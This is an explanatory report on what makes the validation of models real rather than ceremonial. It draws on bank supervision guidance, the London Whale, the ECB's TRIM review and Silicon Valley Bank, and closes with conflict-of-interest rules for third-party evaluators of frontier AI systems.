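# Independence and incentives of those who validate AI systems they did not build

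## What validation is and what makes it real

In model validation, people who did not build a model judge whether it is fit for its intended use. Bank supervisors in the United States have issued guidance on this work since at least 2000, and auditors and safety evaluators now do similar work on AI systems. Suppose a bank's lending division wants to buy a model that estimates an applicant's probability of default from income, debts and payment history. The vendor has sent the bank's validator a description, a table of accuracy figures and a login for submitting test applications. It will not send the code or the training data, which it treats as trade secrets, and the lending division wants her approval by the end of the month.

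She could spend that month on work that would expose a bad model, or she could just check the description for missing chapters and sign. The two reports might look much alike to later readers.

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies theories and assumptions to turn input data into estimates. Two bank supervisors issued the guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. People in AI use the word more broadly, for any trained system, including those that write text or carry out tasks on a computer. The developer is the company or team that built the model. A vendor model is one that its user buys or licenses from an outside developer, often without seeing the code, data or method. The validator is the person or institution that judges the model without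 having built it.

Validators hold very different positions. The woman at the bank belongs to a unit inside the firm that will use the model. Her employer bears the loss if the model is bad, so somebody above her has a reason to want the truth even if the lending division does not. A hired auditor, such as a consultancy that checks a recruitment tool for bias, works for a fee, often paid by the firm whose tool it is checking. An outside evaluator of a frontier AI company (a developer of the most capable general-purpose models) usually comes from a nonprofit, a specialist firm or a government institute. The evaluator might study whether a new model could help an attacker break into computer systems. It depends on the company for access and sometimes for permission to publish. If the evaluator is wrong, much of the harm may fall on people who have no connection with the company.

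### Effective challenge

Bank supervisors call validation that works "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve and OCC described it as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get it changed, and said it depended on incentives, competence and influence. In 2026 they rewrote the guidance with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the term but restates its conditions. Challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization to get changes made.

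Suppose the validator at the bank knows lending but not machine learning. The vendor's accuracy table looks excellent because some applicants in the test data were also in the training data, so the model had already been trained on their answers. She does not know to ask about the overlap, and she approves a model that will be less accurate on new applicants.

If the validator had the expertise but not the independence, she would spot the overlap but record it as a minor documentation point, because her bonus rises with the volume of loans the new model approves. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that business staff who use a model have a similar bias and seldom challenge a result that benefits them.

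A validator who is expert and has no stake in the outcome can still fail if she lacks the authority to get her findings acted on. For example, she might advise a bank's head of lending not to use a model until the vendor reruns its test. But if the head of lending signed the contract three weeks earlier, the bank might file her report and launch the model on schedule, even if her analysis was flawless.

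These cases suggest asking of any validation, in any industry, whether it could have led to rejection or change. The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC comes close to this question. The agencies suggested that a validator's influence would show in a pattern of actual cases where validation had changed a model or its use, and they wanted banks to reject models whose faults were too severe to fix.

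A validator's approval is evidence that a model is sound only if she is more likely to approve sound models than unsound ones. Suppose she approves 95 of every 100 sound models and 20 of every 100 unsound ones. Her approval then multiplies the odds that a model is sound by 95/20, or nearly five. A colleague who approves every model multiplies the odds by 100/100, or one, so his approval is no evidence of soundness, however long the accompanying report is.

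A validator's track record is some evidence of whether its validation is real, but it does not settle the question. A unit that has rejected nothing in five years may have been reviewing good models, or developers may have learned to fix faults before submitting. A unit with hundreds of recorded changes may have asked only for minor edits to the documentation. The circumstances of the particular review are usually more revealing. They include whether the decision was still open when the validator started, whether she ran any test that the model could have failed, and whether she had settled beforehand what would count as failing. It also matters who had the power to go ahead over her objection, and whether that person would have had to give reasons.

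### How validation becomes a ceremony

Validation is ceremonial when people carry it out and document it, but it could not have led anyone to reject or change the system. Capture, lack of resources and lack of access can each cause this, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

A validator is captured when she serves the interests of those she should be checking. This can happen without a bribe or a conscious lie. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract interprets an ambiguous result in the client's favor, and does so again the year after. If capture leaves a trace, it is usually that findings became less severe between the draft and the final report without any new evidence.

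Even an honest validator can have too many models to review and too little time. The consultancy KPMG, in a retrospective on the 2011 guidance, writes that heads of model risk had to manage "growing model inventories with flat budgets", while validators spent much of their capacity on models that posed immaterial risk and on box-ticking tests. KPMG sells advice on this subject, which is a reason to discount its account somewhat. But it is plausible that if every model needs a review every year, reviews on a flat budget become less thorough as the number of models grows.

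The problem with the login is lack of access. The validator may have the skill, time and will to do the work but still be unable to see the evidence that would settle the question. Frontier AI models pose the same problem on a larger scale. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) lists the information that a model's owner may want to keep from evaluators or the public, starting with the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The owner may have good reasons for this, since weights are expensive to produce and a thief could use them to run the model.

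The conditions of effective challenge do not include access. The supervisors were thinking mainly of a unit inside the bank, and in 2011 they told the model's owner to give validators all the information they need. An outside evaluator is entitled to that much information only if a contract or law requires it. The bank standard therefore needs to include access as a condition before it can be used for outside evaluation.

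One way to tell the causes apart is to ask whether more staff or more access would change what the validator finds. An overworked unit will start to find problems if its staff doubles. A captured unit will still approve the system, perhaps in a longer report, even if it also gets the developer's code. The causes can also occur together. An honest validator who could not see the training data can still say so prominently and lower her confidence to match. If a report doesn't mention such a gap, lack of access is probably not the whole explanation.

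### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

Bankers know the 2011 guidance as SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter (SR stands for Supervision and Regulation). The FDIC adopted it in 2017. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which is roughly a third as long. The OCC announced the change in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and gave as reasons its supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling.

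| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in view | All banks under the Federal Reserve and OCC; from 2017 also FDIC banks, mainly those with $1 billion or more in assets | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates through theories and assumptions | Only complex methods; simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules fall outside |
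| Periodic review | At least once a year for each model | No fixed interval |
| Validators' pay | Tied to the quality of validation and to critical, unbiased review | No mention |
| Models with severe faults | Rejection, if the faults are beyond repair | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment, where warranted |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |

Generative AI produces text, images or code; agentic AI plans and carries out actions. Vendor models remain in scope, with lighter expectations than before.

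The law firm Orrick wrote in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the agencies had "de-emphasized" independence. This reading rests on one sentence in SR 26-2, where the agencies write that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure".

Taken alone, the sentence departs less from earlier guidance than it seems to. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that independence is "not an end in itself" and should be judged by actions and outcomes. They also let developers do some validation work, so long as an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks.

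The larger change is the loss of the detail around that sentence. SR 11-7 called for validators who generally had no stake in whether a model passed, and who had explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings. It also directed internal auditors to ask whether validators had "the right incentives to discover and report deficiencies". SR 26-2, from the Federal Reserve and other agencies, contains none of this. It refers only to "sufficient independence" to stay objective and notes that development and validation groups may have conflicting incentives. A bank that moved its validators into the development team would once have had to justify the move against SR 11-7's specific expectations. Today an examiner who objected would have to show that the reviews themselves lack rigor, which takes far more work than reading an organization chart.

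The agencies also state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model risk management. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that SR 11-7 was also formally nonbinding. But SR 11-7 tied several provisions to "supervisory expectations", which left banks unsure what would happen if they departed from it.

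### The case for the change and the case against

Supporters of the new guidance point to how the old guidance worked in practice. According to Orrick, industry feedback and the OCC's own commentary indicated that people were applying SR 11-7 more prescriptively than intended, especially at community banks. In 2025 the OCC had to tell those banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (PYMNTS, 2025) reports a broader complaint from the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for banks, that outdated supervisory frameworks were slowing the deployment of tools against fraud and other risks. A bank also loses something when it keeps a worse fraud detector for a year because the better one is waiting in a queue.

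A bank can satisfy every rule about reporting lines with a validation unit that lacks the skill to find problems. If effective challenge means that a review could have changed the outcome, supervisors should examine the review itself.

When the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, called for the repeal of SR 11-7 in April 2025, senior model risk executives, who run validation at banks, disagreed. Risk.net's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* reported that they wanted consistent supervision and audit of models. The guidance may have made their departments important, but they also carried much of the burden the lobby group was complaining about, and they know better than most what happens when a validator says no to a profitable business line.

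A validator probably needs an ally outside the bank, because part of her standing comes from there. When the head of lending asks why he should wait, she can answer that the examiner will want to know. A promise of no supervisory criticism weakens that answer. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports a related concern about supervision in general. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for criticizing banks, arguing that these policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI-enabled risks.

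The sentence about organizational structure looks defensible. The loss of outside backing looks more serious, though how serious depends on the bank. At banks where senior management already wants to hear bad news about its models, SR 26-2 frees validators from routine work on trivial ones, but at other banks validators have lost some of the little outside backing they could cite. The new guidance is eight months old, and either effect will take much longer to show up in losses.

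A separate dispute concerns the agencies' exclusion of generative and agentic AI, which they justified by calling these systems "novel and rapidly evolving". A contributor to the blog of FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, thinks they were right, because SR 11-7 suited systems whose soundness could be expressed in a few equations and was always awkward for a system that its vendor updates every week without notice. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now sort out the problems of such AI themselves. This objection has some force, because these are often the systems whose workings a bank's validators can see least.

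The agencies still expect a bank's general risk management to cover whatever SR 26-2 leaves out, and both state and federal supervisors have since given examiners their own material. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group of state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. On November 4 the OCC (2026) issued an examiners' framework for "super intelligence", its new name for AI, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. The framework ranks risk by consequences rather than technical sophistication, so a simple agent authorized to start payments may deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. The OCC suggests "more independent validation" for the uses with the most serious consequences. But the framework sets no supervisory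 expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank that deploys an agent authorized to start payments still largely decides for itself how independent its validators should be.

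## What supervisors found when bank validation failed

Outsiders usually learn how a bank reviewed a model only after the model has failed, when investigators can demand the emails, draft reviews and test results. The fullest such record covers a model that JPMorgan Chase approved in January 2012 and withdrew in May. The European Central Bank (ECB) has also inspected models at 65 banks without waiting for a loss, and its findings are less dramatic but more representative.

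### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. People in the market nicknamed one of these traders the "London Whale" for the size of his positions. According to a bank document among the exhibits in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the portfolio's positions grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end of that year and $157 billion on March 30, 2012.

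The bank limited its traders' risk partly through value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on a stated share of days, such as 95 in 100, if markets behave much as they have in the past. The teaching case *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019) recounts that the investment office exceeded its VaR limit for four days in a row in January 2012. According to an internal email from that month, this happened because traders had been adding to certain positions since late December. The model then in use was therefore picking up a real change in the portfolio.

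Under the bank's rules, a unit over its limit had to start cutting its exposure at once, unless everyone who had set or accepted the limit agreed to a one-off exception. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and the bank's chief risk officer approved a temporary increase. The investment office was also preparing a new model, under which the same positions would fall back below the limit.

The model's author was a mathematician in London who reported to one of the traders. After the losses, the bank set up a Management Task Force, which found that he had never built a VaR model before and had asked for more support than he received. The investment office had good reasons to want a new model. The old one dealt poorly with the risk that many companies default together, which mattered more as the portfolio changed, and stricter capital rules were coming. The office had started work on the replacement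 in 2011, well before the breach.

The push for approval is harder to defend. On January 23 the trader told the mathematician to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". An email later that week estimated that the new method would cut the investment office's VaR from more than $115 million to about $76 million. The writer expected final approval on Monday, January 30, and added: "Limit issues should therefore cease beginning from Monday." The investment office switched to the new model that day.

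### What the reviewers noticed and let through

JPMorgan's policy required an independent Model Review Group to approve a VaR model before anyone used it. The group found a serious fault: the investment office was calculating VaR by hand in spreadsheets, a process the reviewers called "error prone". Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the task force's description of staff copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another.

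The reviewers approved the model anyway, with a plan for the investment office to automate the calculation. According to the task force, the reviewers had no basis for thinking the office could do this on the promised schedule. The office never did it, and neither the reviewers nor the office's own risk managers checked. An unchecked plan like this can be worse than none, because later readers of the file will see that someone found the problem and assume it was fixed.

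The testing was also weak. The reviewers concentrated on the model's mathematics and on test results that the investment office had supplied. They asked for only limited back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with the gains and losses that followed. They assumed that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate, so they did not compare the new model's figures with the old one's.

That theory assumed what the review was supposed to establish. If a new model cuts measured risk by a third or a half while the positions stay the same, at least one of the models is badly wrong, and a validator needs to know which. She could start by finding the positions that account for most of the difference and working out by hand what each would lose in a bad week. She wouldn't need to be a better mathematician than the developer to do this.

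Such a check might also have exposed an arithmetical error that the bank found only after it had withdrawn the model. To measure how far a rate had moved, the mathematician meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new values, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum, which is twice the average. A rise from 100 to 120, for example, would have been recorded as about 9% instead of 18%. The error halved every movement it affected, which made the portfolio look safer than it was. The task force could not establish how much the error lowered VaR overall or when it entered the spreadsheet, so it may not have been there for the reviewers to find in January.

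The bank also discovered that the investment office was pricing certain contracts with software that the mathematician had written and the Model Review Group had never examined. When the reviewers approved the model, they had assumed that the office was using a different, approved program. An approval covers a particular version of a system, so somebody has to check that people are still using that version.

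The task force found "some evidence" that the pressure had led the reviewers to hurry, and thought that this may have made them more willing to overlook the operational flaws. It was right to be cautious, because nobody has shown that the reviewers would have withheld approval if they had taken another month.

Investigators recorded more about weak staffing around the review group than about the group's size. Some of the investment office's risk managers did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge its practices. Its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders were building their positions. The valuation control group was supposed to check the prices that traders assigned to their own holdings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which penalized the bank in September 2013, found this group ineffective and too close to the traders.

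These price checks failed in much the same way as the model review. In April 2012 bank staff wrote to each other that the investment office had valued its positions at "the most advantageous levels", which made its losses look smaller. The bank's finance staff reviewed the valuations in May and left them unchanged. In July the bank restated its first-quarter results and cut net income by $459 million.

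### How much of the loss the model explains

The bank's first-quarter results showed an average daily VaR of $67 million for the investment office. On May 10, Dimon said the bank had found the new model "inadequate" and gone back to the old one, which put the figure at $129 million, according to Treasury & Risk's *Traders Didn't Grasp Risks* (2012). The new model had therefore left out about half of the risk that the old one measured. If a trader's measured risk halves while his limit stays the same, he can double his positions without breaching it. The Senate subcommittee put the eventual loss at at least $6.2 billion.

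The validation was not to blame for the whole loss. Even the corrected VaR of $129 million was only about 2% of the bank's loss. VaR describes a bad day in ordinary markets, and the traders' main problem was that they could not sell. According to an internal estimate from April 2012, their net position in one index equaled 10 to 15 days of the whole market's trading. Better validation could not have made a one-day VaR figure an adequate warning of that problem.

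Managers also had other warnings. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the investment office's risk limits and advisory thresholds in the first four months of 2012, and the trading went on through most of them. A correct VaR figure would probably have been harder to ignore, because the January breach had already reached the chief executive. If the old model had stayed in place, he and the chief risk officer would have had to keep approving exceptions or order the traders to cut back. A real review would probably have forced that decision weeks earlier, while the positions were far smaller.

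Much of this account comes from the bank itself. Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, was also co-chief executive of JPMorgan's corporate and investment bank. In Fortune's *JPMorgan's London Whale review inside job* (2013), former SEC chairman Harvey Pitt said that hiring outside law firms did not make the findings any less biased when JPMorgan employees directed the work. His criticism is fair, especially of the findings on directors and senior executives. The findings on the model are easier to trust because they embarrass the bank and because the Senate subcommittee obtained and published several of the emails they rely on.

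JPMorgan Chase accepted consent orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC in January 2013. The OCC's order listed poor development and implementation of models among the bank's failings. In its *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing for investors, the bank announced that the board's risk committee would get more systematic reports on model approvals and would have to agree to the hiring or firing of the chief risk officer. The board also halved Dimon's pay for the year, to $11.5 million.

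JPMorgan approved the model despite having an independent review group and a written policy. SR 11-7, the supervisors' guidance on model validation, had by then been in force for nine months. The OCC also had examiners at the bank, and the Senate subcommittee criticized them for failing to question a model that had lowered the portfolio's apparent risk so sharply.

### The ECB's review of internal models

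The ECB's findings are harder to blame on a few reckless traders than the London Whale is, because its inspectors went to banks that had not suffered a scandal.

European banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, if supervisors approve the models. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, chiefly shareholders' money. A bank with a lower estimate of its risk needs less capital for the same loans, so almost everyone at the bank would like the estimate to be low. A validator who finds that it should be higher is telling her employer that it needs more capital.

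The ECB and national supervisors began a targeted review of these models, known as TRIM, in 2016. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB project report on TRIM* (2021), supervisors wanted to check whether the models met the rules and gave reliable, comparable results, and to apply the same standards in every country. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) groups the results by type of risk and has a separate part on general topics, the ECB's heading for matters such as governance and internal validation.

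Between 2017 and 2019 supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 large banks, examining models of credit risk, market risk and the risk that the other party to a trade defaults. The ECB (2021) reported more than 5,000 findings and estimated that about a third were material, for example because they affected a bank's capital requirement or its governance. That is an average of 25 or more findings per investigation, around eight of them material.

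Banks had to have internal validators for these models, many of which had been in use for years. The validators may have known about some of the faults and been unable to get them fixed, and they must have missed others. Both reflect badly on validation at these banks, but the totals don't show how many faults were known and how many were missed. The totals also combine faults in the models with faults in how banks governed them, so they measure the validators' performance only indirectly.

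On balance, the errors understated risk. The ECB ordered banks to correct the faults by set deadlines, and its measures raised risk-weighted assets for the models concerned by 12%, or about €275 billion, according to its press release. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and other holdings, each scaled by its estimated risk, and capital requirements are a percentage of that total. At the basic international minimum of 8%, an extra €275 billion requires about €22 billion more capital.

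The corrections added up to a large increase, as one would expect if developers tend to resolve doubtful choices in the bank's favor and validators tend to let them. Corrections of honest mistakes in both directions should have roughly canceled out.

Another possible explanation is that supervisors look harder for underestimates than for overestimates. They also sometimes demand a safety margin where data are poor, even if nobody knows that the estimate is wrong, and some of the 12% probably reflects such margins. But a validator is also supposed to notice poor data and ask for a margin. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, in some cases subject to conditions, so it evidently did not regard the whole system as unsound.

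The ECB's guide to internal models, revised in July 2025, explains how the ECB interprets the rules. Validators must be separate from the staff who develop the models and from those who grant the loans. The guide describes three ways to separate developers from validators. The strictest is to put them in different units that report to different senior managers. The units may instead report to the same manager, or a smaller bank may keep both groups in a single unit with separate staff. Banks that choose a looser arrangement need additional safeguards. The ECB also expects banks that use machine learning to be able to explain their models and to justify added complexity by better performance.

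European supervisors still examine reporting lines closely, whereas American supervisors shifted their emphasis away from organizational structure in SR 26-2. The London Whale case gives some support to both views. The Model Review Group's separation from the traders on paper did not help much. But the mathematician who built and ran the model reported to a trader with a strong interest in its output, and this did real harm.

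### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which California's regulator closed on March 10, 2023, got rid of an unwelcome risk figure by changing one assumption, whereas the traders at JPMorgan had needed a new model.

The bank had taken in large deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Depositors could leave at any time, so to estimate how a rise in rates would affect it, the bank had to assume how long they would stay. Assuming a longer stay made its cheap funding look more secure and a rise in rates look less harmful.

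A simplified example shows how much a bank's estimated losses depend on how long it assumes depositors will stay. Suppose a bank holds $100 of bonds, funded by $90 of deposits and $10 of shareholders' money. The bonds lose 5% of their value for each percentage point that rates rise, so a two-point rise costs $10. If the bank assumes that depositors will leave soon, the value of what it owes them might fall by 1% per point, offsetting $1.80 of the loss and leaving shareholders to lose $8.20. If it assumes that they will stay for years, that value might fall by 4% per point, offsetting $7.20 and leaving shareholders to lose only $2.80.

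Silicon Valley Bank had breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the bank's failure. In April 2022 the bank lengthened the assumed life of its deposits, which lowered the measured risk without changing the actual risk. The Federal Reserve considered the change poorly supported because the bank had little historical data, its deposits had grown very fast, its customers were unusual, and rising rates generally make depositors leave sooner.

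The bank based the new assumption partly on a study by an outside consultant. Such a study offers little protection if the bank wants a particular answer and decides how to use the study, even though hiring an outsider may look like independent validation. The Federal Reserve also found that when the bank failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, it switched to less conservative assumptions in those tests too. For about eight months of 2022, the bank had no chief risk officer, the executive best placed to object.

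Supervisors told the bank in November 2022 that its simulations of interest-rate risk were unreliable. It failed four months later, after depositors tried to withdraw tens of billions of dollars within two days. Without the bad assumption, the simulations would have continued to show the bank in breach of its limit for most of a year in which it could still have reduced the risk. The assumption did not directly cause the run, though, and correcting it would not have made the bonds worth more.

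The Federal Reserve was reviewing a failure that happened under its own supervision, so it had some of the same conflict as JPMorgan's task force. A separate review by its inspector general, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), recommended that supervisors get guidance on assessing "both forward-looking risks and relevant financial indicators". Neither review was a study of model validation, and the case is better evidence about changes to assumptions than about validators' skill.

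A validation unit with a yearly schedule can miss such changes. It may examine the whole model in January and never hear that someone altered one number in April. A sensible rule would require that any change that would end a limit breach go to a validator before it takes effect, however small the change looks. The validator and the people who set the limit should also see the result under the old assumption.

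### The UK's principles and what is known about compliance

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, put several of these lessons into a formal statement, *SS1/23* (2023). Its five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly. They took effect on May 17, 2024.

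Two of the PRA's expectations bear directly on the JPMorgan case. Whoever approves a model should make sure that people act on the validators' recommendations, which JPMorgan's reviewers neglected to do. A bank should also give a named senior manager overall responsibility for model risk, so that supervisors know whom to ask if a condition lapses.

*PS6/23* (2023), the PRA's response to the consultation, limits the principles to firms with permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. Even at those firms, the PRA judged stress-testing models against an older statement until April 2026, as Lagan explains in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, an article for the consultancy Grant Thornton. Stress tests estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession. Leaving them under separate rules was strange, given how Silicon Valley Bank had treated its own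 stress tests.

There is little public evidence on how well banks meet the principles. Bailey's letter to bank finance chiefs, *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL* (2025), reports the PRA's findings on the models that banks use to estimate future loan losses in their accounts. Its message on models, as summarized in Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA Dear CFO letter thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL* (2025), was that model risk "remains elevated" and that banks must keep challenging whether their processes respond to new risks. The PRA named no bank and relied partly on other validators, drawing on reports by the banks' auditors and on discussions with them.

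In January 2026 the PRA listed model risk management among its priorities for international banks, according to Financial Institutions News' *PRA publishes 2026 supervisory plans* (2026). Supervisors do not usually prioritize something they think banks have mastered, so the listing suggests that the PRA still sees weaknesses. But this is weak evidence, and it does not show whether British banks are rejecting more bad models than they did before 2024.

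### Warning signs

The table lists signs that someone outside a bank or an AI company could look for in a validation. The last sign is the clearest link between JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank.

| Warning sign | Evidence | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Approval under a deadline | JPMorgan's traders pressed the reviewers and expected approval on a particular Monday | The planned launch date and the date the review began |
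| Conditions that nobody follows up | JPMorgan's investment office never automated its spreadsheets | A list of open conditions, with the age and owner of each |
| Validators too few or too junior | JPMorgan's risk managers felt unable to challenge the office; Silicon Valley Bank lacked a chief risk officer | Models per validator, and whom the validators report to |
| Tests borrowed from the developer | JPMorgan's reviewers relied heavily on the investment office's own results | The tests that validators designed and ran themselves |
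| Hardly any rejections | JPMorgan's reviewers passed a model with a known fault; ECB inspectors found thousands of faults at banks that had their own validators | Rejections and major changes over several years |
| A change that removes an unwelcome result | JPMorgan's new model and Silicon Valley Bank's new assumption both eased a limit breach | Today's result under the old model or assumption |

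The evidence on deadlines, conditions and borrowed tests is detailed but comes mainly from one approval at one bank. The evidence on staffing concerns risk managers and price checkers more than model validators. Of these signs, the one about rejections has the weakest support, because the cases document approvals that should have been rejections and contain no rejection rates.

There is also a selection problem, because investigators start from a disaster and work backward, so they hardly ever study validations that worked. Suppose they find a tight deadline in eight out of ten failures. If eight out of ten successful validations also had tight deadlines, a tight deadline would not help an outsider tell which validations were likely to fail. JPMorgan's reviewers approved many other models around that time, but nobody has published how many of those approvals were rushed and turned out fine.

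The ECB's review suffers less from this problem, because its inspectors did not choose banks based on losses. But its published totals do not show whether banks with better-staffed or more independent validators had fewer faults. The ECB presumably has the records to make that comparison, which would be more useful than another inquiry into a famous failure.

For now, the signs of weak validation that deserve most weight are those with a clear mechanism behind them. A validator who only rereads the developer's test results will miss any error in the developer's spreadsheet, whether or not this happens often. A condition attached to an approval cannot make a model safer if nobody checks it. Tight deadlines and small teams are weaker signs, since a good validator can sometimes work fast and a small unit may have few models to review. They are reasons to ask more questions before trusting an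 approval, but they do not show on their own that it was worthless.

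## Checking a validator's ties to the developer

JPMorgan's model reviewers did not report to the traders whose model they approved, and anyone could have confirmed this from the bank's organization chart. An outside validator's ties to a developer are harder to trace, because they include shares, past jobs, jobs the validator hopes to get, marriages and grants. These ties matter more now that AI companies are working with more outsiders. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, but that questions remain about how independent the field is.

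A tie to the developer can make a validator's approval less informative, though it does not show that her judgment is wrong. Suppose a validator approves 95 of every 100 sound models and 20 of every 100 unsound ones. Her approval then multiplies the odds that a model is sound by nearly five. If a job offer from the developer leads her to approve 50 of every 100 unsound models, her approval multiplies those odds by less than two. Outsiders seldom know these rates, so they have to judge her approval by her ties.

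### How to go through the ties

Whoever commissions a validation can start by listing the people who could influence its result: the staff who do the work, the managers who can edit or delay the report, the validator's board, and its owners or largest donors. A second list covers the companies that stand to gain or lose from the result: the developer, its main investors and its direct competitors. The commissioner then asks about past, current and expected ties between each person on the first list and each company on the second. She should do this before anyone has seen results, because afterward it is tempting to excuse a conflict in a validator whose findings are welcome.

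The size of a tie matters as well as its existence. Suppose an evaluator earns $150,000 a year and owns $20,000 of the developer's shares. A harsh report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost her $1,000. She also hopes for a job at the developer that pays $600,000 a year, and the harsh report would cut her chance of getting it from 30% to 10%. Losing 20 percentage points of a chance at a $450,000 raise has an expected cost of $90,000 in the first year alone. A rule that made her sell her shares but ignored the job would remove about 1% of her incentive to go easy on the developer.

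The usual remedies are disclosure, recusal and a ban. With disclosure, readers learn about a tie and must decide how far to discount the findings, which few of them can do well. Recusal takes the conflicted person off the review, or off the part that the tie affects. It works for an analyst but not for a director who signs every report. A ban rules out the arrangement altogether, for example by disqualifying any evaluator that the developer owns. It protects best against bias, but it can exclude the most knowledgeable people from the review.

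The table matches each tie with the remedy that seems to fit it best. Many actual rules are milder.

| Tie | How it could bend a judgment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer owns or governs the validator | The developer can replace managers or cut the budget after a bad report | Ban |
| Staff hold shares in the developer | A severe finding lowers the value of their shares | Sale of the shares, or recusal |
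| Staff currently work for the developer | They would be judging their own employer | Ban on taking part |
| Staff recently worked for the developer | Loyalty to old colleagues, or a grudge against them | Disclosure, with recusal from anything they worked on |
| Staff have a job offer or are in job talks | A severe finding may cost them the job | Recusal |
| Staff consult for the developer | They may hope for more work | Recusal if current, disclosure if over |
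| A relative or close friend works there or owns shares | The household gains from a mild report, or a friend suffers from a harsh one | Recusal for the household, disclosure for others |
| A large donor has a stake in the developer | The validator may fear for its next grant | Disclosure of the stake and the size of the grant |
| A competitor owns part of the validator | The competitor gains from a harsh report and might learn secrets | Ban on control, disclosure of small stakes |
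| Staff helped design the model or its safeguards | They may be slow to find fault with their own work | Recusal from that part |

### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organizations that evaluate AI systems or study how to evaluate them. According to its *Governance* page, the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which published AEF-1, its standard for third-party evaluations, on December 4, 2025.

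Section 2.2 of the AEF-1 standard requires an evaluator to be able to state that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires that the evaluator have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Its more specific questions include whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider [the developer] or its direct competitors". Another part of the section covers equity that a competitor holds in the evaluator. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), a detailed attack on the standard by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, quotes or describes these clauses.

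AEF-1 prohibits control by the developer but handles other conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure, so an evaluator with a serious conflict can satisfy section 2.4 by reporting it.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) is an open letter, with more than 100 signatories, about evaluators who work inside an AI company for a period. It states that evaluation organizations "should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies" and should have no other significant commercial business with them. Evaluators should also refuse any payment that depends on their findings. These conditions rule out such ties with any frontier company, including competitors of the one under review. But they are only requests, and companies decide whether to choose evaluators who meet them.

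The condition about other business could exclude many large firms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture as one of its evaluators, along with the nonprofits METR and SecureBio. To meet the Forum's condition, a consultancy would have to show that it had no other significant business with any frontier company, which would be hard for a firm that advises corporations on technology. Under Anthropic's own narrower test, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Every outside evaluator fails the operational part to some degree, because it needs the company's permission to see the models.

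METR studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems, and it has worked with most of the large American developers. On its website, it promises to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a test from METR's conflict policy. Staff are to write down the full details of any potential conflict and what the people concerned did on the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would "have materially less trust in the assessment".

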